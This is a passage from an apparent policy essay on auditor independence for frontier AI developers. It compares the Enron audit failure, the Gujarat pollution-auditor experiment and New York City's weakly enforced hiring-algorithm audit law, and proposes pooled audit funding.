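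Financial auditing shows what can go wrong. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act moved the power to hire and dismiss them from managers to independent directors. It also created a public board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audit firms.

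The accord copies only part of this. A board committee will receive the auditor's report, but the published terms don't give the committee the power to choose the auditor, and nobody outside the company will inspect the audit.

The problem is worse in AI because there are few developers. An auditor needs at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one to 15 per cent of its fees, the upper figure used in financial auditing, and ten to keep each one to 10 per cent. The accord has six signatories. A large accounting or consulting firm could stay under the limit because it has other business, but a specialist that audits only frontier developers could not.

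A pooled fund would end direct payments from developers to their auditors. Every large developer would contribute, and an independent body would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. Illinois already has part of such a system, because it will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, though it does not plan to use the money for audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

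The best evidence for pooled funds comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The other half were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other engineers sometimes repeated these auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

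The experiment changed several things at once, so the pooled money may not explain all of the result. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy in AI. A second auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again, but may honestly disagree with the first about whether a safety control is adequate. Developers would also object to showing their trade secrets to an auditor they had not chosen. The assigning body could meet most of that objection by letting a company reject an auditor for a specific reason, such as poor security or a recent job at a rival.

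### How New York City's audit law went unheeded

A law that requires audits doesn't guarantee that they take place. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

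For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

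The published audits had suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which the software selects each group by the highest group's rate. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Nearly all the ratios were above that. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using it or decided that the law did not apply to them.

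Weak enforcement made things worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The Illinois law avoids some of these mistakes. It covers a handful of well-known companies whose revenue is usually easy to establish. From 2027 they must also register with the state emergency agency, which will publish the list, so journalists can quickly notice if one is missing. But training runs are often secret, and each developer will be the first to decide whether a model's training exceeded 10^26 operations. A developer that judges its latest model to be just below that threshold could leave it out of the audit, and the Act gives the agency no express power to inspect the training records.
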